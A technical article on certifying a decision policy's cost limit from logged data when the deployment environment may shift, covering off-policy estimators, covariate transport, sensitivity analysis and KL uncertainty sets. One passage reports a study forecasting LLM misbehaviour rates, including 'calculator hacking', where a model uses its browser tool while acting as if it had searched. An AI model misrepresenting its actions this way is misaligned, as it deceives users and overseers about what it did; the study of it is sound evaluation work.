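# Certifying a policy's cost limit from logged data when the deployment environment may differ

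## What a cost certificate from logged data assumes

Off-policy evaluation methods estimate how a new decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made by another rule. People use them where a trial run would be expensive or dangerous, as with drug dosing, lending or self-driving cars. A decision rule, or *policy*, takes a context (the information available about a patient, a borrower or a user) and picks an action, which results in a cost. The log has one row per decision, with the context, the action and the cost. The *logging policy* is the rule that chose the logged actions, and the *target policy* is the new rule to be checked before it runs.

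A policy often has to keep a cost under a limit, however well it performs otherwise. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) minimises one cost subject to limits on others, each of the form $G(\pi) \le \tau$, where $G(\pi)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ and $\tau$ is the *cost limit*. If the cost is 1 when a harmful event happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the rate of harmful events. The logged costs belong to actions that the old policy chose, so one cannot check the limit by running the old data through the new policy, as one could with an ordinary classifier. Certifying that a policy meets its limit is therefore an off-policy evaluation problem.

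Suppose the logs give an estimated 5% rate of harmful events under the target policy, and the cost limit is 10%. The rate would have to double before the policy broke the limit. Whether that margin is enough depends on how closely the *logged environment* (the distribution of contexts, outcomes and transitions that produced the data) resembles the *deployment environment*, where the policy will run. Most papers on this question maximise a reward and look for its lowest value; the formulas here use costs, so the signs are flipped.

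### Estimating the cost of a policy that never ran

Importance weighting starts from the observation that the log contains the right actions in the wrong proportions. If the target policy would choose a given action in a given context twice as often as the logging policy did, that row should count twice. With $n$ rows, logging policy $\pi_0$ and target policy $\pi$, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, c_i .$$

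The importance-weighted estimate is right on average if the logging policy sometimes took every action the target policy might take (*overlap*), and if the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the cost. For a sequence of decisions, the weight is a product of one ratio per step, which can quickly become very large. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) examines a toy control problem with 20 steps, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. Unweighted returns lie between 0 and 1, but the largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion. The largest observed in 100,000 runs was about 316.

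Fitted Q evaluation, which Le and Voloshin's paper introduced, avoids the ratios and uses repeated regression. Each row now also records the next state $x_i'$. The aim is to learn $Q(x,a)$, the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following the target policy from then on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 on later costs. Starting from an arbitrary guess $Q_0$, round $k$ computes a target for every row,

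$$y_i = c_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(x_i', \pi(x_i')\big),$$

and then fits $Q_k$ to predict $y_i$ from $(x_i, a_i)$. After enough rounds, the average of $Q_K(x, \pi(x))$ over starting states estimates the policy's cost. The variance is usually much lower than with importance weighting. The price is bias, if the regression cannot represent the true function.

Both methods depend on the logged environment, and it helps to see exactly where. Take the probability of a single row under the target policy in some environment $P$, and divide it by the row's probability under the logging policy in the logged environment $P_0$:

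$$\frac{P(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,P(c \mid x,a)}{P_0(x)\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\,P_0(c \mid x,a)} .$$

The usual importance-sampling estimator assumes that $P = P_0$, so the other factors cancel and the importance weight keeps only the middle ones. Fitted Q evaluation makes the same assumption when it uses the logged next state $x_i'$ as the next state at deployment. A certificate based on either method therefore applies only to the logged environment.

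### Three gaps between the logs and deployment

Three separate things can make the logs a poor guide. The policy has changed, the sample is finite, and the environment may have changed. Importance weighting and fitted Q evaluation deal with the changed policy. A confidence bound deals with the finite sample. The simplest one that Thomas and colleagues consider is Hoeffding's inequality, which in terms of cost reads: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

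$$V_{P_0}(\pi) \le \hat V(\pi) + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $V_{P_0}(\pi)$ is the true expected cost in the logged environment and $b$ is the largest value that a weighted cost can take.

In the running example, with weights of at most 10, $\delta = 0.05$ and an estimate of 5%, the upper bound from 1,000 rows is 44%, which is too high to be useful. It falls to 8.9% with 100,000 rows, which is under the limit, and to 5.4% with ten million. A large $b$ makes the bound much looser, which is how a big change of policy makes the sampling problem worse. In the hill-climbing problem, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the average return, which was already known to be above 0. Thomas and colleagues derived a bound that cuts off the long tail of the weights, and it gave 0.154 on the same data, where the sample average was 0.191.

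A cost bound that holds in one environment may not hold in another. Suppose the policy chooses treatments in a hospital where 10% of patients are frail. Under the target policy, 32% of frail patients and 2% of the others suffer a harmful event, which gives the 5% in the logs. At a second hospital, 30% of patients are frail, so the rate is 0.3 × 32% + 0.7 × 2% = 11%, above the limit. The 5.4% bound from ten million rows is still correct for the first hospital. Another ten million rows from that hospital would bring the bound closer to 5%, but the rate at the second would still be 11%. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) says that most policy learning theory gives guarantees under the distribution that generated the data, and that these "cannot certify performance under deployment-time distributional shift".

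*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) provides a fairly direct test of how much this matters in practice. It forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This closes most of the policy gap without importance weights, although the earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model. Many forecasts were good. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

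Williams and colleagues then split the errors into a part due to changed conversations and a part due to differences between their test environment and the production system. The second part contributed more to the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production system, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even that error would be too large for the running example, where it would turn 5% into 12.5%.

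Older logs from a different population give less accurate predictions. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predictions were within roughly a factor of three of production rates. But WildChat contains very little agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks with tools, and the errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with such work were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

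"Distribution shift" and "robust" often refer only to a change in the policy. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), for example, offers a "robust" method for evaluating a new language model from human ratings of an old model's answers. It addresses a real difficulty: over a long answer, multiplying token probabilities makes importance weights collapse towards zero. But the prompts come from the same distribution for both models and the same rater judges the answers, so the environment does not change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sensibly separates coverage problems from shifts. If a new policy reaches situations that the data barely cover, that is a coverage problem. It is a shift only if some mechanism that generates the data has changed.

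### Covariate, outcome and transition shift

*Covariate shift* is a change in the people or situations a policy meets, while outcomes given the context and action stay the same. The second hospital was an example. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a firm that has learned from its American customers which products to recommend and now wants to enter Europe, where the mix of ages, incomes and education is different. A group that was rare in the old market may be common in the new one, and the policy may have served that group badly without anybody noticing, because the group had little effect on the average.

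*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three intensive-care datasets, two American and one Swiss, with 216,536 stays in all. Between any two datasets, 18 to 29 of the 48 time-varying patient measurements differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. I would not rely on those counts, because in samples this large even trivial differences are statistically significant. The two American datasets differed significantly on the most measurements (29), but only seven measurements had a medium or large effect size, against 16 and 18 for the Swiss-American pairs. The shift did affect prediction, though. One network trained on American data scored 0.676 on Swiss patients, while the same design trained on Swiss data scored 0.748, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.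 These models predict sepsis and don't choose treatments, so the study is evidence about the size of the shift and only indirectly about a policy's cost.

*Outcome shift*, also known as concept drift, is a change in what happens given the same context and action. In Blanchet and Si's example, young, educated Americans pay for cloud storage, while the same group in a country with different privacy rules may prefer flash drives. In the hospital example, if the share of frail patients stays at 10% but the harm rate among the others rises from 2% to 8%, perhaps because of a local infection, the overall harm rate becomes 10.4%. Outcome shift is harder to handle than covariate shift because its cause may not appear in any log, and reweighting the recorded contexts can't correct for it.

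The deployment environment can differ from the logged one even when the observations have the same distribution in both. In Wibowo and Santos's example, a robot with a working camera starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time and the camera is mirrored. The robot sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so comparing its observations would not reveal either change.

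*Transition shift* is a change in the distribution of the next state, given the same state and action. It arises only when decisions come in sequence. Suppose every patient arrives stable and gets the same drug, and 10% deteriorate overnight. If 32% of those who deteriorate suffer harm and 2% of the rest do, the rate of harm is again 5%. At a hospital with fewer night staff, 30% deteriorate and the rate is 11%, although patients arrive in the same condition and the risk of harm in each condition is unchanged. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this problem remains even if the target policy is the logging policy. The same policy visits different states once the dynamics change.

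Wibowo and colleagues also list changes in how a policy is implemented, such as when engineers run a model at lower numerical precision to save money. Considering a set of possible environments does not protect against these changes, because the calculation holds the policy fixed.

### The worst-case cost

Before deployment nobody knows which environment the policy will meet. The standard response is to name a collection of environments that it might meet, the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, and to ask for the highest expected cost anywhere in it:

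$$V_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_P\big[c(\pi)\big].$$

Here $c(\pi)$ is the cost when $\pi$ chooses the actions, and the supremum, called the *worst-case cost*, is the smallest number that this cost does not exceed in any environment in the set. Usually the set contains every environment within some radius of the logged one, under some measure of distance between distributions. For the hospital, a simpler set is enough. If only the share of frail patients can change, and it stays between 5% and 25%, the cost is highest at 25%, where it is 9.5%, so the policy passes. If the share can rise to 30%, the policy fails.

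A *doubly robust* estimator combines importance weights with a regression model of the cost and stays unbiased if either the weights or the model is accurate, so it tolerates estimation errors in one of them. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) brought this property to policy evaluation from logged data. A *distributionally robust* evaluation covers a whole set of environments, which, as Blanchet and colleagues point out, doubly robust estimators do not do by themselves.

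What comes out at the end is a number $\hat B$, computed from the logs, with the property that

$$\Pr\big(V_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) \le \hat B\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

If the deployment environment lies in $\mathcal{U}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the logs, the policy's expected cost there is at most $\hat B$. A certificate at 95% confidence does not mean there is a 95% chance that the new hospital is in $\mathcal{U}$, and if the hospital is outside $\mathcal{U}$, the certificate gives no bound on the cost there. When $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the logged environment, the claim reduces to the ordinary certificate.

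The usual sets exclude some environments however large the radius. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, allow only environments in which everything that was impossible in the logged environment stays impossible. No environment in the set can then include a kind of patient whom the first hospital could never have admitted. Patients who were rare but possible cause a different problem. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that the worst case can put extra weight on contexts that are uncommon in the logs, which have the fewest rows to estimate from. More data helps with this by making the estimate of the worst-case cost over a given set more precise, but it does not affect whether the second hospital belongs to the set.

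## Carrying an estimate over to a new population whose covariates are known

An organisation often has data on the people a policy will affect before it has any results for them. A hospital, for example, knows its patients' ages and diagnoses before it tries a new treatment rule on them. If the new population differs from the logged one only in its mix of these recorded features, or *covariates*, one need not assume a worst case. One can estimate the policy's cost in the new population directly, by adjusting the mix of people in the logged data to match.

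Suppose that 80% of the patients in the logs are young and 20% are old, and that under the target policy 3% of the young and 13% of the old suffer a harmful event. The overall rate is then 5%. In a population that is 40% young and 60% old, the rate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 13% = 9%, which is under the limit of 10%. The rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the share of old patients, so it reaches the limit when 70% of patients are old.

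Medical statisticians know this problem well, because people who volunteer for randomised trials differ from patients in general. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) is a tutorial on the problem. A randomised trial is a log whose logging policy assigns treatment at random, so the tutorial's methods apply to policies with little change.

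### What has to stay the same

The calculation applied the 3% and the 13% from the logs to new people. This works only if the average cost of each action in each context is the same in both populations. Dahabreh and colleagues call this "a strong and untestable assumption". No statistical test can check it without outcomes from the new population, so any justification must come from knowledge of the subject.

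Certifying a cost requires stronger assumptions here than comparing treatments does. If an infection in the new population adds two points of harm under every treatment, the estimated difference between two treatments is still correct, but the estimated cost of the policy is two points too low.

The logs must also overlap with the new population, meaning that every kind of patient who will turn up at deployment must have had some chance of being in the logs. The reverse isn't necessary, since patients who appear only in the logs get a weight of zero. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning policies for a new population, states the condition the other way round. It requires everyone in the source population to have some chance of belonging to the target population, which would still allow the target population to include kinds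 of patients who never appear in the logs.

The remaining conditions also apply to ordinary importance weighting. They are overlap in actions and no *unmeasured confounding*, which means that everything that influenced both action and cost was recorded. Randomisation rules out such confounding, as the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which Dahabreh and colleagues reanalyse, illustrates. Among patients who declined randomisation, those who had surgery had an average obstruction of 48% in one main artery, against 32% for those who had only drugs. Among randomised patients, the averages were 36% and 35%. If nobody had recorded the obstruction, surgery would have looked worse than it was in the unrandomised data, because the patients who had it were sicker.

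If conditions have changed and retraining is not feasible, *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) recommends deploying only for covariate values where the trial evidence is strong. This helps when overlap is poor. It helps less with a change in outcomes, the problem it is meant to address, because outcomes can change just as easily where logged data are plentiful.

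### The formula with two ratios

Write $P_0(x)$ for the distribution of contexts in the logs, $P(x)$ for the distribution at deployment, and $\mu(x,a)$ for the average cost of action $a$ in context $x$. Under the assumptions above, the target policy's cost at deployment is

$$V_P(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mu(x,a).$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by $P_0(x)\,\pi_0(a \mid x)$ turns this into an average over the logs:

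$$V_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\big[\, r(x)\, w(x,a)\, c \,\big], \qquad r(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}, \qquad w(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} .$$

The ratio $w$ is the ordinary importance weight, and the new ratio $r$ corrects for the change of population. A change in outcomes would require a third ratio, but the first assumption makes that ratio equal to 1.

In the example, $r$ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for young patients and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for old ones. If the target policy chooses the same actions as the logging policy, $w$ is 1 everywhere and the reweighted logs give 0.8 × 0.5 × 3% + 0.2 × 3 × 13% = 9%, as before.

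Unequal weights waste data. A standard measure of how much is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted rows that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i r_i\big)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{0.8 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2 \times 3^2} = \frac{n}{2}.$$

So 1,000 logged rows have an effective sample size of about 500. At the break-even mix of 70% old patients, it falls to about 390. A change of policy reduces it further, because each row's population ratio is multiplied by its policy ratio. An old patient whose treatment the target policy picks ten times as often as the logging policy gets a weight of 3 × 10 = 30.

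### Weighting

The weighting estimator is the formula with estimates put in for the ratios:

$$\hat V_{\text{W}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat r(x_i)\, \hat w(x_i,a_i)\, c_i .$$

The policy ratio is often known exactly, because somebody designed the logging policy. The population ratio almost never is. One way to estimate it is to pool the logs with the deployment covariates and train a classifier to predict which of the two a row came from. With 1,000 rows of each, the pool has 200 old patients from the logs and 600 from deployment. The odds that an old patient comes from deployment are therefore 3 to 1, and that is the ratio. For the young, the odds are 400 to 800, or 0.5. (If the samples differ in size, one multiplies the odds by the number of logged rows over the number of deployment rows.)

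With many covariates, the choice of classifier matters. Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, simulated a trial and two target populations. In one, the covariates had shifted but kept the same variance, and logistic regression estimated the odds well. In the other, the variances also differed, which violates logistic regression's assumption that the log-odds are linear in the covariates, and its estimates were badly wrong. Boosted trees did much better. One can check for this problem without outcome data by sorting rows into bins by their predicted odds and counting how many in each bin come from each population.

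The other approach fits the ratio directly. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, use least-squares importance fitting, which looks for the function $g$ with the smallest squared distance from the true ratio $r$. That seems to require knowing $r$, but expanding the square removes the difficulty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(g-r)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[g^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[g\big] + \text{constant},$$

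because averaging $g \times r$ over the logs is the same as averaging $g$ over the deployment population. Both remaining averages can be computed from data. In the example, with $u$ for the young and $v$ for the old, one minimises $0.8u^2 + 0.2v^2 - 2(0.4u + 0.6v)$, and the answer is again $u = 0.5$ and $v = 3$.

A few very large weights can push an estimated harm rate above 100%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ prevents this but introduces some bias in small samples.

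### Outcome modelling

The second estimator doesn't use the ratios at all. It has three steps. Fit a regression $\hat\mu(x,a)$ that predicts cost from context and action in the logs. For each of the $m$ people in the deployment sample, with covariates $z_j$, predict the cost of the actions that the target policy would choose. Then average the predictions:

$$\hat V_{\text{OM}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \hat v(z_j), \qquad \hat v(z) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid z)\, \hat\mu(z,a).$$

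The first estimate of 9% in the example came from this formula. Kato and colleagues point out that it is essentially the transport formula that Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim published in 2014. Pearl and Bareinboim asked more generally when a causal effect found in one setting can be computed for another. They used selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with marks on the parts that may differ between the settings. If only the covariates are marked, the effect can be computed with the formula above. Their theory establishes whether the data determine the effect, but not how to estimate it well from a finite sample. Several reviews have since covered estimation, including one by Degtiar and Rose in 2023 and one by Colnet and colleagues in 2024. The 2024 review also makes the connection to policy learning.

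Outcome modelling risks extrapolation. A regression trained on logs in which 80% of patients are young will mostly fit the young patients, but the estimate then relies on its predictions for old patients.

### The doubly robust combination

The third estimator starts from the outcome model's answer and uses the weighted logs to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \hat v(z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat r(x_i)\,\hat w(x_i,a_i)\,\big(c_i - \hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

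Suppose the outcome model is wrong and predicts 5% for everyone, so its estimate for the new population is also 5%. In the logs, young patients do 2 points better than predicted and old patients do 8 points worse. The correction is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 × 8 = 4 points, which brings the total to 9%. Now suppose the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong. The model's errors average zero within each age group, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are, and the total is again 9%.

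Usually the outcome model and the weights are both somewhat wrong. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 11% for old patients when the truth is 13%, and the estimated weights are 0.75 for younger patients and 2 for old ones, instead of 0.5 and 3. Outcome modelling alone gives 7.8%, weighting alone gives 7.0%, and the combination gives 8.6%. The remaining error of 0.4 points is the product of old patients' share of the logs (0.2), the error in their weight (1) and the error in their predicted cost (2 points). Liu and colleagues derive this product form in general. Because the errors multiply, the estimate can be very good when both models are only moderately good, but if both are bad it has a bias that no confidence interval will show.

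Kato and colleagues show that the weights can be wrong even when the logging policy is known, unlike in ordinary off-policy evaluation, because $r$ is still an estimate. They also warn that the standard doubly robust estimator, which weights only by the policy ratio, is no longer doubly robust under covariate shift and is correct only if the outcome model is correct.

Flexible learners also fit their training rows too closely, so their errors on those rows look too small. Kato and colleagues address this with *cross-fitting*. They split both data sets into parts, fit the ratios and the outcome model on all parts but one, compute the estimate on the part left out, and average the estimates over the parts. The ratios and the outcome model are *nuisance functions*, needed only to compute the estimate. With cross-fitting, it is enough for the product of their errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$,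 as happens when each shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

In large samples, the variance of the cross-fitted estimator approaches the lowest that any reasonable estimator can achieve:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\big[r^2 w^2\, \mathrm{Var}(c \mid x,a)\big] + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}_P\big(v(z)\big).$$

The first term comes from noise in the logged costs, magnified by the squares of both ratios. The second comes from sampling the new population. In the example, with 1,000 rows of each kind and no change of policy, the first term is almost 90 times the second, so collecting covariates from more of the new population would hardly help. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, about twice that for the logged population. The approximate 95% upper bound on the 9% estimate is 11.4%, so the policy fails. With 10,000 rows of each kind, the bound is 9.8% and the policy passes.

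### How the three compare in practice

When the outcome model is correct, few methods are more precise than outcome modelling. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated trials that enrolled about 200 of 2,000 people and gave every estimator correctly specified models. The variance of the estimated treatment effect was 0.08 for outcome modelling, between 0.15 and 0.26 for three doubly robust versions, and 4.45 for plain weighting. Normalising the weights reduced the variance of weighting to 1.13. Ignoring the shift produced a bias of 0.77, while no other method's bias exceeded 0.06.

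Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They learned policies from 512 source records for a target population of 2,048, with outcomes that depended on the covariates in a complicated way. The best possible average reward was about 496. The policy chosen by outcome modelling fell short of it by 40.6, the one chosen by weighting by 18.7, and the one chosen by the doubly robust estimator by 5.5. They scored the policies each estimator selected rather than the estimates themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about evaluation. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a regression extends safely to people who are rare in the logs only if it has the right form. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026) reports a growing advantage for outcome regression as the shift increases, but in that simulation the correction the trial had to supply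 was a straight line.

Kato and colleagues turned standard classification data sets into logged decisions, with 800 rows in each experiment. On the Vehicle data with a random logging policy, the doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error of 0.037, against at least 0.21 for the others. On the SatImage data, one of the weighting estimators had a much lower error than the doubly robust estimator (0.022 against 0.154), but that weighting estimator was among the worst on Vehicle. The doubly robust estimator is therefore the sensible default, although these errors are very large for a certificate. On a reward between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.037 corresponds to a typical error of 19 percentage points, while the margin in the running example is five.

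Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, try to improve the outcome model instead of the weights. Their regression averages a prediction fitted to the logs and a base value fixed in advance. The fitted prediction counts in proportion to how common the context and action are in the logs relative to deployment. In the young/old example, it would count six times as much for the young as for the old. Where the logs have little relevant data, the prediction stays close to the base value, so someone certifying a cost could set that value high to be cautious. The method outperformed the baselines in 72% of the test conditions where both the population and the policy changed.

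### A heart-surgery trial

The Coronary Artery Surgery Study compared surgery plus drugs with drugs alone. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to randomisation and 1,319 declined. Dahabreh and colleagues analysed the 1,686 patients with complete records, 731 of whom had been randomised. They estimated what would have happened to the patients who declined, and used only the covariates from those patients.

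Take "operate on everyone" as the target policy and death within ten years as the cost. The results, with the unnormalised versions of the weighting and doubly robust estimators, were:

| Estimate | Surgery | Drugs alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 17.4% | 20.4% | −3.0 points |
| Carried over by weighting | 18.2% | 20.1% | −1.9 points |
| Carried over by outcome modelling | 18.9% | 20.1% | −1.3 points |
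| Carried over, doubly robust | 18.7% | 20.1% | −1.4 points |

The apparent benefit of surgery falls by about half. With a cost limit of 18%, the surgery policy would have passed on the trial's own figure and failed on the other three. But the 95% interval around the doubly robust estimate is 14.5% to 23.3%. With 731 randomised patients, sampling error matters much more than the shift, which was small because the two groups had similar covariates.

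### When only averages are available

Individual records from the new population may be unavailable. *Targeted Optimal Treatment Regime Learning Using Summary Statistics* (2022) notes that large population databases can supply reliable means and medians even when they lack important information about individuals, and that hospitals can share summary statistics much more easily than individual records.

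The usual response is to choose weights that make the averages in the logs match the new ones. Wu and Yang (2021), in *Transfer learning of individualized treatment rules from experimental to real-world data*, use calibration weights of this general kind to fit a trial to a real-world population. Many different weights will match a few averages, so one needs a rule for picking among them. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, pick the distribution closest to the logs in KL divergence, which is the expected log ratio of the two densities. The solution has a simple form. Each row gets a weight proportional to

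$$\exp\big(-\lambda^\top \psi(x_i)\big),$$

where $\psi(x)$ lists the features whose averages are known and $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes them match.

If age has only two values and the new hospital reports that 60% of its patients are old, this gives back the weights of 0.5 and 3, and nothing is lost. With three ages, a single average no longer settles the matter. Suppose that harm rates are 2% at age 40, 5% at 60 and 20% at 80, and that the new hospital reports only a mean age of 60:

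| Population | Aged 40 | Aged 60 | Aged 80 | Mean age | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 50% | 40% | 10% | 52 | 5.0% |
| Closest match to the logs | 26.4% | 47.2% | 26.4% | 60 | 8.2% |
| Everyone the same age | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60 | 5.0% |
| Two extremes | 50% | 0% | 50% | 60 | 11.0% |

The method of Sutter and colleagues would report 8.2%, a pass, but the true value could be anywhere from 5% to 11%. They justify the method with a theorem about large random samples from the logged population. If such a sample happened to have a mean age of 60, its make-up would almost certainly be close to the second row. But a second hospital's patients are not a random sample from the first hospital, so their ages may be distributed quite differently.

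Sutter and colleagues add a safety margin by taking the highest cost over all distributions that match the known averages and lie within a KL radius $\rho$ of the reweighted data. The probability that the true cost exceeds this bound falls roughly as $e^{-\rho n}$. However, the "true cost" here is the cost under whichever matching distribution is closest to the logged population. The margin therefore covers sampling error but isn't guaranteed to bound the cost at the 11% hospital.

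In their test on heart-disease data, they trained a classifier on 20 patients drawn from the oldest fifth of the men in a set of 303. For some radii it did about as well as one trained on the whole set. The known averages in that test included the average of the label, so the method had access to the disease rate in the target population. Someone with no outcomes from deployment can't expect to know that rate. If the other averages are also unknown, the only option is to bound the cost over a range of possible populations.

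### Risk factors that nobody recorded

The three estimators agreed fairly well on the heart-surgery data, which Dahabreh and colleagues take as a sign that the results were not due to the choice of model. But all three used the same seven covariates, so an unrecorded eighth would have biased them all in the same direction. A *sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong such a factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

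Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that the error is a product of two things when the factor acts linearly. One is how strongly the factor changes the treatment effect. The other is how much its average differs between the populations among people with the same recorded covariates. Their result is about the difference between two treatments, so the factor matters only if it is an *effect modifier*, meaning that it changes one treatment's result more than the other's. For the cost of a single policy, the same derivation gives

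$$V_P(\pi) = V_{\text{adjusted}} + \mathbb{E}_P\big[\eta_\pi(x)\,\Delta(x)\big],$$

where $V_{\text{adjusted}}$ is the estimate from recorded covariates, $\eta_\pi(x)$ is the effect of one unit of the factor on cost under the policy, and $\Delta(x)$ is the difference in the factor's average. Any unrecorded cause of harm now counts, even one that acts equally under every treatment.

Suppose the logs don't record kidney disease, which adds 10 percentage points to the risk of harm at any age. If the disease is 10 percentage points more common in the new population than among logged patients of the same age, the harm rate rises by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, from 9% to the limit of 10%.

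Asiaee and colleagues recommend a comparison with something measured, which makes it easier to judge whether that is plausible. They put both quantities on a scale that doesn't depend on units, so that one can ask whether an unrecorded factor might be as strong as a particular recorded one. In the example, age adds 10 points of risk and the share of old patients rises by 40 points, so age accounts for the 4-point rise from 5% to 9%. An unrecorded factor with a quarter of that influence would use up the remaining margin.

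Sometimes the logs record a factor and the deployment data do not. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) treats this case separately from the one where neither records the factor. The first case is much easier, because one can estimate the factor's effect from the logs and has to guess only how common it is in the new population. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, directly specify how far average outcomes differ between the populations for people with the same covariates, without modeling a factor. In the example, a difference of one point at every age is enough to reach the limit. This is the most general approach, but as Asiaee and colleagues object, its parameters are hard to interpret.

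Ek and Zachariah treat the weights as uncertain. They assume that the true odds of belonging to the target population, given all recorded and unrecorded factors, differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor $\Gamma$ in either direction. To find a reasonable $\Gamma$, they measure how much the odds change when they leave out one recorded covariate at a time. They tried this on data from a US health survey, with fish consumption as the action and mercury in the blood as the cost. Leaving out age, income or education changed the odds by a factor of less than 2, so they consider values of 1.5 to 2 credible if no unrecorded factor is stronger than these. Even with $\Gamma = 2$, they could certify with 90% probability that a person who eats little fish has a mercury level below 8 micrograms per litre, a guidance limit for women of child-bearing age. The mercury levels came from a model fitted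 to the survey, not from a trial.

That certificate covers one person's outcome, but the same assumption also bounds the average cost, which is what a cost limit applies to. If no weight is more than $\Gamma$ times its estimate and costs are never negative, the average cost is at most $\Gamma$ times the estimated average. For the population with 60% old patients, this bound is 9% × $\Gamma$, which reaches the limit at $\Gamma$ = 1.11 and is 13.5% at $\Gamma$ = 1.5. The bound is pessimistic because the average cost reaches it only if the unrecorded factor identifies exactly the patients who come to harm. A less pessimistic bound requires a limit on how well the factor predicts harm, as in the kidney-disease calculation.

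## Ways to define how far the environment may move

Reweighting needs a description of the new population. Without one, or when something other than the mix of patients may change, we can say at most that the deployment environment is probably not far from the logged one. A certificate then needs a definition of "far". According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central question is which shifts to treat as plausible.

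Each definition below measures how far an environment $P$ is from the logged environment $P_0$. Finding the worst case directly requires searching over every distribution in the uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys *dual* formulas that replace this with a search over one or two numbers, and the sets here need only one. Any value of that number gives a valid upper bound on the cost, which is useful for certification because an inexact search can only make the bound higher than necessary.

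In the formulas, $C$ is the cost under the target policy, and averages without a subscript are over the logged environment. The formulas assume the logged distribution is known, so they do not address the problem of estimating it from a finite log.

### KL divergence

The KL set contains every environment with

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log \frac{P}{P_0}\right] \le \delta .$$

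With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Blanchet and colleagues draw one such set around the joint distribution of contexts and outcomes, so a single radius $\delta$ covers covariate shift and outcome shift together. The worst-case cost is

$$\sup_{P} \mathbb{E}_P[C] = \inf_{\alpha > 0}\Big\{ \alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big] + \alpha\delta \Big\}.$$

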